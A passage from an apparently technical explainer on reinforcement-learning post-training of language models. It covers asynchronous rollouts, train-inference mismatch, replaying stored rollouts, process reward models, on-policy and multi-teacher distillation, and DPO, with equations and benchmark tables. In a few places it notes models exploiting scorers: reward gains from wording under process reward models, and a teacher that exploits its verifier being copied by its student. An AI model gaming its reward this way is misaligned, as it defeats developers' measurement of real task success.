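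CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation) limits the ratio that weights each word's gradient, but keeps every word in the update. PPO may soon drop a rare word that starts a useful correction, because the word's ratio passes the limit. *Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026) lists clipped importance sampling among the techniques that kept a trillion-parameter run stable.

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) gives all the tokens in a rollout the same weight, *w*<sup>1/*T*</sup>. If every token in an 8,000-token rollout is 1% more likely than before, the exact weight is about 10<sup>35</sup>, while GSPO's weight is 1.01, which corrects very little. GSPO works mainly through clipping, which drops whole rollouts whose average ratio has moved too far from 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a related mask that removes rollouts with negative advantages if their average ratio is extreme.

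### How much lag is too much?

Ordinary PPO has an additional problem with old rollouts, because it measures the clipping limit from the policy that generated them. Suppose a good token had a probability of 0.20 when the software sampled it and has 0.26 now. Its ratio is 1.3, so PPO ignores it before the update has even begun. Fu and colleagues separate the two roles of the old policy:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}\hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{prox}}},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

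Here π<sub>prox</sub> is the policy just before the current training step and ϵ is the clipping limit. The first factor weights each token to correct for lag, and in the example this weight is 1.3. The ratio being clipped then starts at 1, so the token can still contribute.

Fu and colleagues tested this decoupled objective by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths for 250 steps with different maximum lags. Without lag, the model scored 42.0% on AIME 2024, and the system processed about 129,000 tokens per second.

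| Maximum lag | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, decoupled objective | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% | 269,000 |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 357,000 |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% | 357,000 |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 372,000 |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% | 382,000 |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% | 397,000 |

With the decoupled objective, a lag of up to 8 updates lowered the score by at most one point. Ordinary PPO did much worse at lags of 4 or more, and at 4 the model ended below its starting score of 29.3%. PPO did better at 8 than at 4, which suggests that chance instability in single runs affected these scores. Nearly all of the speedup came from the first two updates of lag, so there was little reason to allow more on this task. Tasks that use tools may need more lag, because some of their rollouts take hours.

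Over complete runs with the same number of steps, the asynchronous system took 14.8 hours instead of 41.0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 31.1 hours instead of 51.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on code. Final scores differed by no more than 0.2 points for either model.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger lags by training a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with rollouts up to 10 updates old. They used one weight per rollout, truncated at 8. This setting had delayed collapse longest among the truncation and masking methods they tried. The effective share of the batch still declined and then collapsed, the KL divergence between the old and current policies jumped, and accuracy fell sharply.

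Their method, VCPO (variance controlled policy optimisation), changes two things. It lowers the learning rate when the effective share falls:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}$$

where η is now the normal learning rate, ρ<sub>off</sub> the effective share of the current batch and ρ<sub>on</sub> the share measured with fresh rollouts. If the share drops from 90% to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third. VCPO also replaces the average reward with the baseline that minimises variance under importance weighting,

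$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|S_i\|^2\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|S_i\|^2}$$

This is the weighted baseline from the discussion of gradient noise, with the squared importance weights added. Huang and colleagues compute the actual gradient lengths in a single backward pass instead of approximating them from token probabilities.

VCPO kept training stable at lags of up to 128 updates on maths and general reasoning, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, on a long maths task with tools and a lag of only 2, it matched the best synchronous accuracy after about 42 hours instead of 105, while a run with truncated weights collapsed. This doesn't show that a lag of 128 would also save time.

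Huang and colleagues conclude that noisy updates cause the collapse. Their experiments don't fully establish this, because the effective share falls when the two policies move apart for any reason. A lower learning rate also slows that movement, so VCPO could help even if noise were not the original cause.

### Identical weights, different probabilities

Policy lag disappears if the trainer uses every rollout before changing the weights. Training-inference mismatch remains. Let *v* be the version of the weights that generated a token and *k* the version now in training. The ratio that the trainer sees is

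$$\frac{\pi_k^{\text{train}}}{\pi_v^{\text{gen}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_k^{\text{train}}}{\pi_v^{\text{train}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_v^{\text{train}}}{\pi_v^{\text{gen}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

At zero lag, *k* = *v* and the first factor is 1, but the second may differ from 1. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the generator and trainer run different code because the generator works token by token while the trainer processes whole rollouts in batches. Even the same code can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding can then change the sum. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in 4-bit arithmetic, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

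The generator and the trainer usually give a token nearly the same probability, but occasionally the difference is huge. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which the generator gave a probability of almost 1 and the trainer almost 0. They proposed truncated importance weights to correct for the mismatch, and several open-source libraries soon added them.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, generation software that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly, to test whether mismatch alone can ruin a run. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, making one update per batch so that there was no lag. The reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the standard generator, but kept rising with VeXact and reached 0.534.

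They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which makes several updates per batch and needs the old policy's probabilities for clipping. A trainer can recompute these probabilities with its own software or use the ones the generator recorded. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With the standard generator, the reward collapsed to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps when the trainer recomputed the probabilities, and sank to about 0.4 when it used the recorded ones.

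Recomputation fails because it divides by probabilities that the tokens weren't sampled from. Using the recorded probabilities fixes that, but the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the model, and the improvement may not carry over to the generator's version. Over the first ten steps of a run on grade-school maths, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. The measured KL divergence, the usual warning sign, was also unreliable. Under recomputation, it stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

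Mismatch can also make clipping harmful. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a run by the company Fireworks on GLM-5.2 in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. An otherwise similar run with exactly matching software clipped no tokens and stayed stable. But small mismatches are often harmless in short runs. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with mildly rounded weights in the generator, and training without correction stayed stable and did as well as training with it.

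### Why small mismatches accumulate

Marek and Ryabinin trace the instability to a systematic push that has nothing to do with which answers are right. Take the earlier toy model with two possible answers. Suppose the trainer gives the first answer a probability of 0.25 and the generator gives it 0.30, and that every answer earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the average gradient should be zero. But the gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for the first answer and −0.25 for the second, and the generator's samples average

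$$0.30 \times 0.75 - 0.70 \times 0.25 = 0.05$$

Each update therefore pushes the trainer's probabilities towards the generator's. If the generator's probabilities were fixed, the push would stop once the two matched. But the generator then receives the new weights and distorts them again in the same way, so its probabilities move too and the error builds up.

For one token after a given prefix, write *q* for the generator's distribution, *s* for the token's gradient and *s̄* for its average under *q*. Then

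$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

where *R* is the advantage. Only the second term depends on which tokens led to better rewards. The group baseline makes the advantages sum to zero over a whole group, but not at each point in the text. After a promising start the average advantage is positive, and training pulls the trainer towards the generator. After a mistake it is negative, and training pushes the trainer away.

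Score centering removes the drift exactly by subtracting *s̄*, the average gradient under the generator's probabilities, from each token's gradient. In the toy model, the two gradients become 0.70 and −0.30, which average to zero under those probabilities. Unlike an importance weight, the correction doesn't depend on which token the generator sampled, so rare tokens can't make it very large. Some bias remains because the link between tokens and rewards is measured on the generator's text instead of the current policy's.

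Computing *s̄* exactly requires the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Marek and Ryabinin store the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximate the rest from the trainer's probabilities. In the running example, this would mean storing about a billion numbers per step. Storing only 32 tokens per position worked equally well in their tests.

Score centering matched or beat the importance-sampling methods on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters when the generator used rounded weights, and its advantage grew as the rounding became coarser. With old rollouts, combining score centering with importance weights worked better than using importance weights alone. Score centering is therefore most useful when a developer deliberately generates rollouts at low precision to save time, because the generator's token probabilities then can't exactly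 match the trainer's.

### Removing the mismatch

If the two programs run at the same precision, developers can instead make them compute exactly the same numbers. Both programs must then use the same kernels (the low-level routines that run on the GPU) and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to eliminate the mismatch completely because doing so slows generation too much, but more recent measurements suggest that the slowdown can be modest. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an 8.7% reduction in generation throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

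REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact, is based on the view that exact agreement still matters in asynchronous training, even though the policies already differ. Its developers found that the part of the ratio due to lag changes smoothly as training proceeds, and importance weights can correct it. The part due to mismatch fluctuates, and its effects persist even with importance weights. REINFORCE Zero therefore aligns the kernels and then applies ordinary per-token weights, without clipping them or rejecting any rollouts.

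According to Shen and colleagues, the method trained stably for 20,000 updates. It ran at lags of 2 and 8 on maths and learned at a lag of 64 on tasks with tools. It completed training steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training with aligned kernels. Both used the slower aligned kernels, so the comparison isolates the gain from asynchrony, but it measures steps per hour, not the time to reach a given accuracy.

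The result at a lag of 64 is compatible with the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw at a lag of 10. They multiplied the ratios over the whole rollout, which makes the weights extremely noisy, whereas REINFORCE Zero uses each token's own ratio. Their software also had ordinary mismatch. An experiment that varied kernel alignment and the type of weight separately, at the same lag, would show how much each contributes. For now, a lag of a few updates with per-token weights is well supported. When a run becomes unstable for no obvious reason, kernel alignment looks like a better first step than ever stricter clipping.

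### Reusing stored rollouts

A trainer that can handle old rollouts can also use them more than once. If generation takes 80% of a synchronous step, making two updates from every batch cuts the time per update by 40%. Hugging Face's TRL library has a setting for this. But each reuse adds lag and brings no new attempts at the problems. AReaL uses each rollout only once to keep its data fresh.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every rollout from complete runs. They then tried to repeat a 1,000-step run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by training from the same initial weights on the stored rollouts, with the same update rule. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose briefly, then fell to almost zero by step 100. With truncated importance weights, accuracy followed that of the original run until about step 600, then dropped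 sharply.

The baseline explains how this can happen. Let π be the policy that wrote a stored batch, *p* its success rate and π̂ the policy in the repeated run. For right-or-wrong rewards, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(r-p)\,\nabla\log\hat\pi\right] = p\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\nabla\log\hat\pi \mid r=1\right] - p\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\nabla\log\hat\pi\right]$$

The first term pulls π̂ towards the correct rollouts, and the second pushes it away from all the rollouts. The second term is zero when the two policies are identical, but once rounding or chance makes them differ, it drives them further apart.

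Sheng and colleagues therefore dropped the rewards. They took the stored batches in order and made one supervised update on each, raising the probability of every rollout, right or wrong. The new model's scores stayed close to the original's throughout the run, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. Supervised training pulls the model towards whichever policy produced the text. In a live run, the generator changes along with the trainer, so this pull can build up into drift. Stored rollouts don't change, so training on them in order leads the model through the same sequence of policies as the original run.

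The order of the batches mattered. When the model trained on them in reverse, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it reached earlier rollouts. The last batch was often enough to recover only the final performance. Repeated training on its 4,096 rollouts, 0.1% of the total, brought the 1.7-billion-parameter model to within one point of the original on three benchmarks. On logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves, the same method cut the gap from 71.9 points to 0.9. A 360-million-parameter model needed more data on grade-school maths, where the gap was 5.2 points with the last batch and 0.9 with the last 50 batches.

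Sheng and colleagues infer that much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution of answers, and much less into learning it once samples exist. Their experiments support this for models of up to 4 billion parameters on maths, science questions and puzzles. The search is still necessary, because the useful last batch of rollouts exists only after the full run. Stored rollouts are more useful for passing on the results of a completed run. They also trained a single model on rollouts from separately trained specialists, and used one model's rollouts to train another.

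## Can a denser signal extract more from each rollout?

A verifier reduces an 8,000-token rollout to a single 0 or 1. A developer can try to learn more from each rollout by scoring its steps or even its individual tokens, instead of reducing the compute each rollout takes.

### One bit per rollout

The information in a reward depends on how hard the reward was to predict. If a rollout succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

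$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5, 0.81 at *p* = 0.25 and 0.08 at *p* = 0.01. In the last case, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in 100 rollouts, and an expected failure provides about 0.015. Length doesn't appear in the formula. At *p* = 0.01, rollouts of 8,000 tokens yield one bit for every 99,000 tokens generated.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman used this limit to predict that reinforcement learning would need very few trainable parameters. Training on 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each provides at most 320,000 bits, while even the smallest standard LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. In the experiments, LoRAs of that size learned as well as full fine-tuning.

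A blog post, *sft v rl* (2025), proves the limit for a simple model of the problem. The policy writes its rollout without knowing the right answer, so only the reward adds new information about that answer. The gradient may have billions of entries, but it is computed from the rollout and the reward, so it can't contain more information about the answer than they do. For problems with a single right answer, the post also derives a tighter limit for groups. Rollouts that end in the same answer must get the same reward, so *G* rollouts reveal at most log<sub>2</sub>(*G* + 1) bits. That is 4.1 bits for a group of 16, or about 262 bits for a step of the running example, instead of 1,024.

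Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares these numbers with those for pretraining. He estimates that each token of pretraining text provides up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. An agent that writes a million tokens before it passes or fails gets at most one bit in total. The post *bits per sample* on Dwarkesh Patel's website adds that a model starting from a very low success rate would spend most of its training getting almost no information from the reward.

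### Why a few bits can be enough

These numbers are upper limits on the amount of information and don't measure how useful it is. Ord points out that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, has little value, whereas success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task.

A demonstration also contains less information about how to succeed than its length suggests. In a reply summarised in *sft v rl*, the machine-learning researcher Ahmad Beirami puts the amount at log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits regardless of length, or 6.6 bits at a success rate of *p* = 0.01. If developers collect demonstrations by filtering the model's own rollouts, they need about 100 rollouts to find one at that rate, which brings the yield back to 0.07 bits per rollout.

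*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, develops this into an explanation. Most of the bits in a text concern incidental choices, and the gradients they produce are noise for the task. If only the number of bits mattered, fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts would beat reinforcement learning, but in practice it does worse. The essay accepts that the limit still matters when a model has a lot to learn. Reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch, and it works on pretrained models because they need only a small change.

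Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small that change can be by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school maths with only 13 trainable parameters (208 bits). Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 trainable parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

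The gains look smaller in the paper's other set-up, where the same model already scored 88.2% on these problems before training. Training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, averaged over six maths benchmarks. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Still, the experiment shows that a large rise in accuracy can require very little new information. Ord suspects that the shortage of bits instead limits breadth, so models improve on the tasks they train on but pick up few other abilities.

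### Scoring the steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It is usually a language model with an added output that gives a probability *q<sub>k</sub>* that step *k* is correct. With labels *c<sub>k</sub>* of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \left[c_k\log q_k + (1-c_k)\log(1-q_k)\right]$$

Labeling the steps takes the most work. People can do it, but they are slow and make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known set of step labels, are wrong. Software can instead label each step with the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer, as in VinePPO, but here the labels are used only to train the process reward model.

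Once trained, the process reward model scores all the steps of a rollout in a single pass, which takes little compute unless the policy is much smaller than the reward model.

The trainer also has to turn the scores into rewards without encouraging padding. If every acceptable step earned 0.9, a solution padded to 40 steps would earn 36, while a concise 10-step solution would earn 9. Rewarding the change in score at each step avoids this, because the changes add up to the final score minus the initial one. The process reward model then plays much the same role as a critic, except that a critic keeps learning from the current policy's results.

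Training against process reward models has given discouraging results. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward, so much of the gain had come from wording. In another, which used a process reward model's score as the outcome reward, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. A fixed process reward model also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Wilhelm and Kao compared reward systems and found no clear benefit from scoring steps. Step scores could still help when a verifier also checks the final answer.

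### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation uses another language model, called the teacher, to score every token. The student, which is the policy in training, writes a rollout as usual. The teacher then processes the finished text and gives the probability that it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens. The advantage of token *y<sub>t</sub>* is

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

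where π<sub>*T*</sub> is the teacher and π<sub>θ</sub> the student. The advantage is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does, and negative if it considers it less likely.

Suppose the student has to add up the primes below 20 and starts its list with 1, which is not a prime. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
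|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| "," | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "2" | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 |

The teacher penalises the mistake itself. If the student then adds correctly, it gets 78 instead of 77, and the teacher should penalise that answer very little, because 78 follows from the list. A verifier would give every token in the rollout the same negative advantage. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

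Averaged over the tokens the student might write at a given position, the advantage is the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}[\hat A_t] = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

Training with this advantage lowers the divergence at that position. Differentiating the sum gives the average of log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>*T*</sub>) ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>, plus the average of ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>, which is zero. A policy-gradient step with advantage *Â<sub>t</sub>* therefore moves exactly against the gradient of the divergence. The method does not account for how a token changes the contexts that follow it. Thinking Machines Lab tried crediting each token for later ones too and saw no improvement.

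The calculation is the same as for the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the teacher in place of the reference model and no other reward. This KL divergence is called "reverse" because it is averaged over the student's text. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the divergence in the other direction, but doesn't train the student to recover from its own mistakes.

Because the advantage doesn't depend on other rollouts, the method works with one rollout per prompt and has no degenerate groups. It can also train on unfinished rollouts. The extra computation is one forward pass through the teacher. In the running example, a teacher as large as the student would add 25% to the operations in each step.

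### What distillation saves

The Qwen3 developers compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers. According to their figures, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes, reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment, starting from a model of the same size that scored 60% after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. Reaching 70% by further fine-tuning would take an estimated 2 million prompts and about 9 times as many operations as distillation, or 30 times as many if the teacher still had to write the answers. That estimate extrapolates well beyond the measured range.

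In the most direct comparison, the teacher and student had the same architecture. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original model. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. The denser signal allowed shorter rollouts and smaller batches, which accounted for part of the reduction. In another test, the student nearly matched the teacher after training on 5,120 rollouts from a single prompt.

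None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. A developer who needs only one model and has no teacher would use 1% to 2% more compute by training a teacher and distilling it than by using the teacher directly. The comparison measures how much compute a student needs to copy a skill that a teacher has already learned through reinforcement learning. It agrees with Sheng and colleagues' finding that stored rollouts can reproduce much of a completed run. Distillation does save compute when a suitable teacher already exists, when the student is smaller, or when several teachers have to be distilled into one student.

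The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised the score to 83%, and the student kept its new knowledge.

### Several teachers, one student

Companies often want one model that is good at maths, coding and conversation, but training on all three at once can make these skills interfere with one another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) to avoid this. The developers first fine-tune a general model, then use reinforcement learning to train a specialist copy for each domain. Finally, the general model learns from its own rollouts, with the specialist for each prompt's domain as its teacher.

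Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared this with other ways to combine skills. They trained specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering from one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement the combined model kept, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Share of the specialists' improvement |
|---|---|
| Average the specialists' weights | 33% |
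| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% |
| Fine-tune on the specialists' rollouts | 82% |
| Add up the specialists' weight changes, with tuned coefficients | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% |
| MOPD | 94% |

MOPD's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is modest, and mixed training scored slightly higher on AIME 2025. But MOPD performed more evenly across domains. It came close to the specialists' performance after about 25,000 to 30,000 rollouts in each of two domains, where mixed training needed 150,000 or more. Training each specialist had already taken a similar number. On the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the combined model matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.2 points on the other two.

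Separate training also lets each team choose its own rewards and settings, and a failed run affects only one specialist. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model with two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve. The number of teachers hardly affects the computation, since only one scores each rollout. But twelve models of 250 billion parameters don't fit on the GPUs together, so Solar's developers keep the teachers in ordinary memory and load one at a time.

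### Using the teacher's whole distribution

The advantage defined above uses only the token the student wrote, so it is noisy. In the earlier example, suppose the only possible first tokens were "1" and "2", with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 for the student and 0.02 and 0.98 for the teacher. The advantage would be −3.00 if the student wrote "1" and +0.49 if it wrote "2". A trainer that compares the full distributions would compute the exact divergence at that position, 0.90, whichever token the student wrote.

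Full distributions take far more data. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one step of the running example would involve about 1.2 trillion teacher probabilities instead of 8.2 million. Beam and Solar Open 2 still use full distributions, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 does too. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training a model with seven teachers, using only their probabilities for the sampled tokens.

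Evidence is mixed on whether it is better to use only sampled tokens or to compare the teacher's and student's distributions. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about later research, reports that the sampled-token version is brittle on long rollouts. Chang, Wu and colleagues also found that comparing distributions worked better in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026). But Ma and colleagues got 94% of the specialists' improvement with sampled tokens and 91% with the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. The choice seems to matter little when the teacher and student are already similar.

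### When the teacher is too different

A stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B, the student scored 45.6% on AIME 2025, about the same as before distillation, compared with 51.5% with the specialist. With the 64-token version, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9%. The initial divergence per token between student and teacher was 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. When a teacher assigns low probability to most of the student's text, the training signal mainly indicates what to avoid, and the teacher's probabilities may be unreliable on text so unlike its own.

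*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher must offer something the student has not already seen in training. A teacher's higher benchmark score does not guarantee either condition. The two models also normally need the same tokenizer, so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens. Specialist teachers trained from the student's own checkpoint automatically share its tokenizer, as *Intern-Med* (2026) points out.

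Even specialists with a common origin can move too far from the student for ordinary MOPD to work well. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined six specialists trained with extensive fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Ordinary MOPD recovered only 30% of the specialists' average improvement, and the best method of merging weights recovered 42%. They then started from an average of the student's and specialists' weights, which made the student's likely next tokens more similar to the teachers'. They also chose prompts that a specialist solved and the student didn't, gave each teacher equal weight, and used a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher to limit drift. Together with a short final stage for skills that still lagged, these changes recovered 97%. The specialists were only 3.6 points better than the student on average, so the difference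 between 30% and 97% is 2.4 points.

Chang and colleagues also found that the starting point matters more than the details of distillation. Their original vision-language model scored 58.1% on average and reached 66.5% after 50 distillation updates. A model made by merging five specialists, averaging their weight changes, scored 67.6% before any distillation and 69.8% after 50 updates. They cite a study of text models by Xie and colleagues in which fine-tuning on the specialists' answers matched MOPD when its settings were well tuned. It therefore makes sense to try merging or fine-tuning first if the specialists are close to the student, and to merge before distilling if they are far from it.

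### Going beyond the teacher

Distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student learns the teacher's errors along with its skills. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student writes text to which the teacher assigns high probability. This prevents the student from exploiting strange text that a reward model would overrate, but it doesn't prevent the student from copying a teacher that learned to exploit its own verifier. *Motif 3* turns off verifier rewards during distillation, so nothing in that stage would discourage the student from copying such exploits.

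Improving reliably on the teacher requires a signal from somewhere else. MiMo-V2.5, as *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes it, adds an advantage based on the outcome of the rollout:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,\hat A^{\text{outcome}}$$

Suppose the student finds a correct solution that the teacher would rarely choose. A token with a probability of 0.40 for the student and 0.20 for the teacher has a distillation advantage of −0.69, so distillation alone would make it less likely. If the correct rollout has an outcome advantage of 0.75 and α = 1, the total is +0.06, and training makes the token slightly more likely. The outcome term needs a verifier or reward model, so it brings back that scorer's errors and some of the noise of ordinary reinforcement learning.

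Developers can also train better teachers. Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction-following specialists, starting from their combined model, then distilled the specialists back into that model. The new specialists reached 103% of the original specialists' improvement, and the combined model rose from 94% to 99%. The second round of distillation helped only because another round of reinforcement learning had first found better answers.

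## Which post-training methods are practical for which tasks?

On-policy distillation usually takes the least compute when a suitable teacher exists. Without one, the choice of method depends on whether it is practical to score every rollout reliably and whether there is enough compute for the number of rollouts needed to average out gradient noise. Some methods avoid part of the work of generating and scoring rollouts by learning from a fixed set of answers.

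### Learning from fixed answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the policy on pairs of answers in which people or a judge preferred one to the other. It needs no new rollouts and no separate reward model. Its loss follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π<sub>ref</sub> exp(*r*/β)/*Z*, where the rescaling factor *Z* depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

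$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z* cancels. Substituting this reward into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected answer *y*<sup>−</sup>:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

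At the start of DPO training, the trained model and the reference model are identical and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With β = 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities fell by 1 and 6, so DPO can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the log-probability of the rejected answer falls further.

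DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it can't correct mistakes that the policy starts making only during training. Wu and colleagues therefore ran it in repeated rounds. In each round, the model wrote ten new answers per prompt, a validator checked them, and the current policy became the new reference. This keeps DPO's simple loss but requires generating and checking new answers each round.

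Rejection sampling generates several answers to each prompt in a single pass, then fine-tunes the model on the best ones. With a right-or-wrong reward, its first update points in the same direction as that of REINFORCE without a baseline. Wrong answers contribute nothing, so the model doesn't learn what to avoid. With a reward model, keeping the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence from the original model of only about 1.8 nats, which limits how much the model can exploit the reward model's errors in one round.

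### Three cases with the same budget

The estimates below use the 32-billion-parameter model from the running example, with 1,024 rollouts per update and one server of eight H100s. The server alternates between generating and training, and the estimates ignore switching time. An H100 costs $3.28 an hour, the average of the rental quotes collected in November 2026 for *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026). As before, the GPUs run at 40% of their peak speed whenever they can process tokens in parallel.

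The chat answers are 500 tokens long, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores them. All 1,024 answers fit in memory at once, so generating them is limited by arithmetic speed and takes about 10 seconds. The time per update also includes a pass through the reference model to compute the KL penalty. The maths solutions are the 8,000-token rollouts of the running example.

For the agent tasks, each rollout reads 75,000 new tokens and writes 25,000, as in the earlier 50-turn example, and takes an hour. This is a modest assumption, since NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* allows up to 100 model calls per training rollout, and a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer mentions attempts that use hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens. Each sandbox costs an assumed $0.10 an hour, including while it runs the hidden tests.

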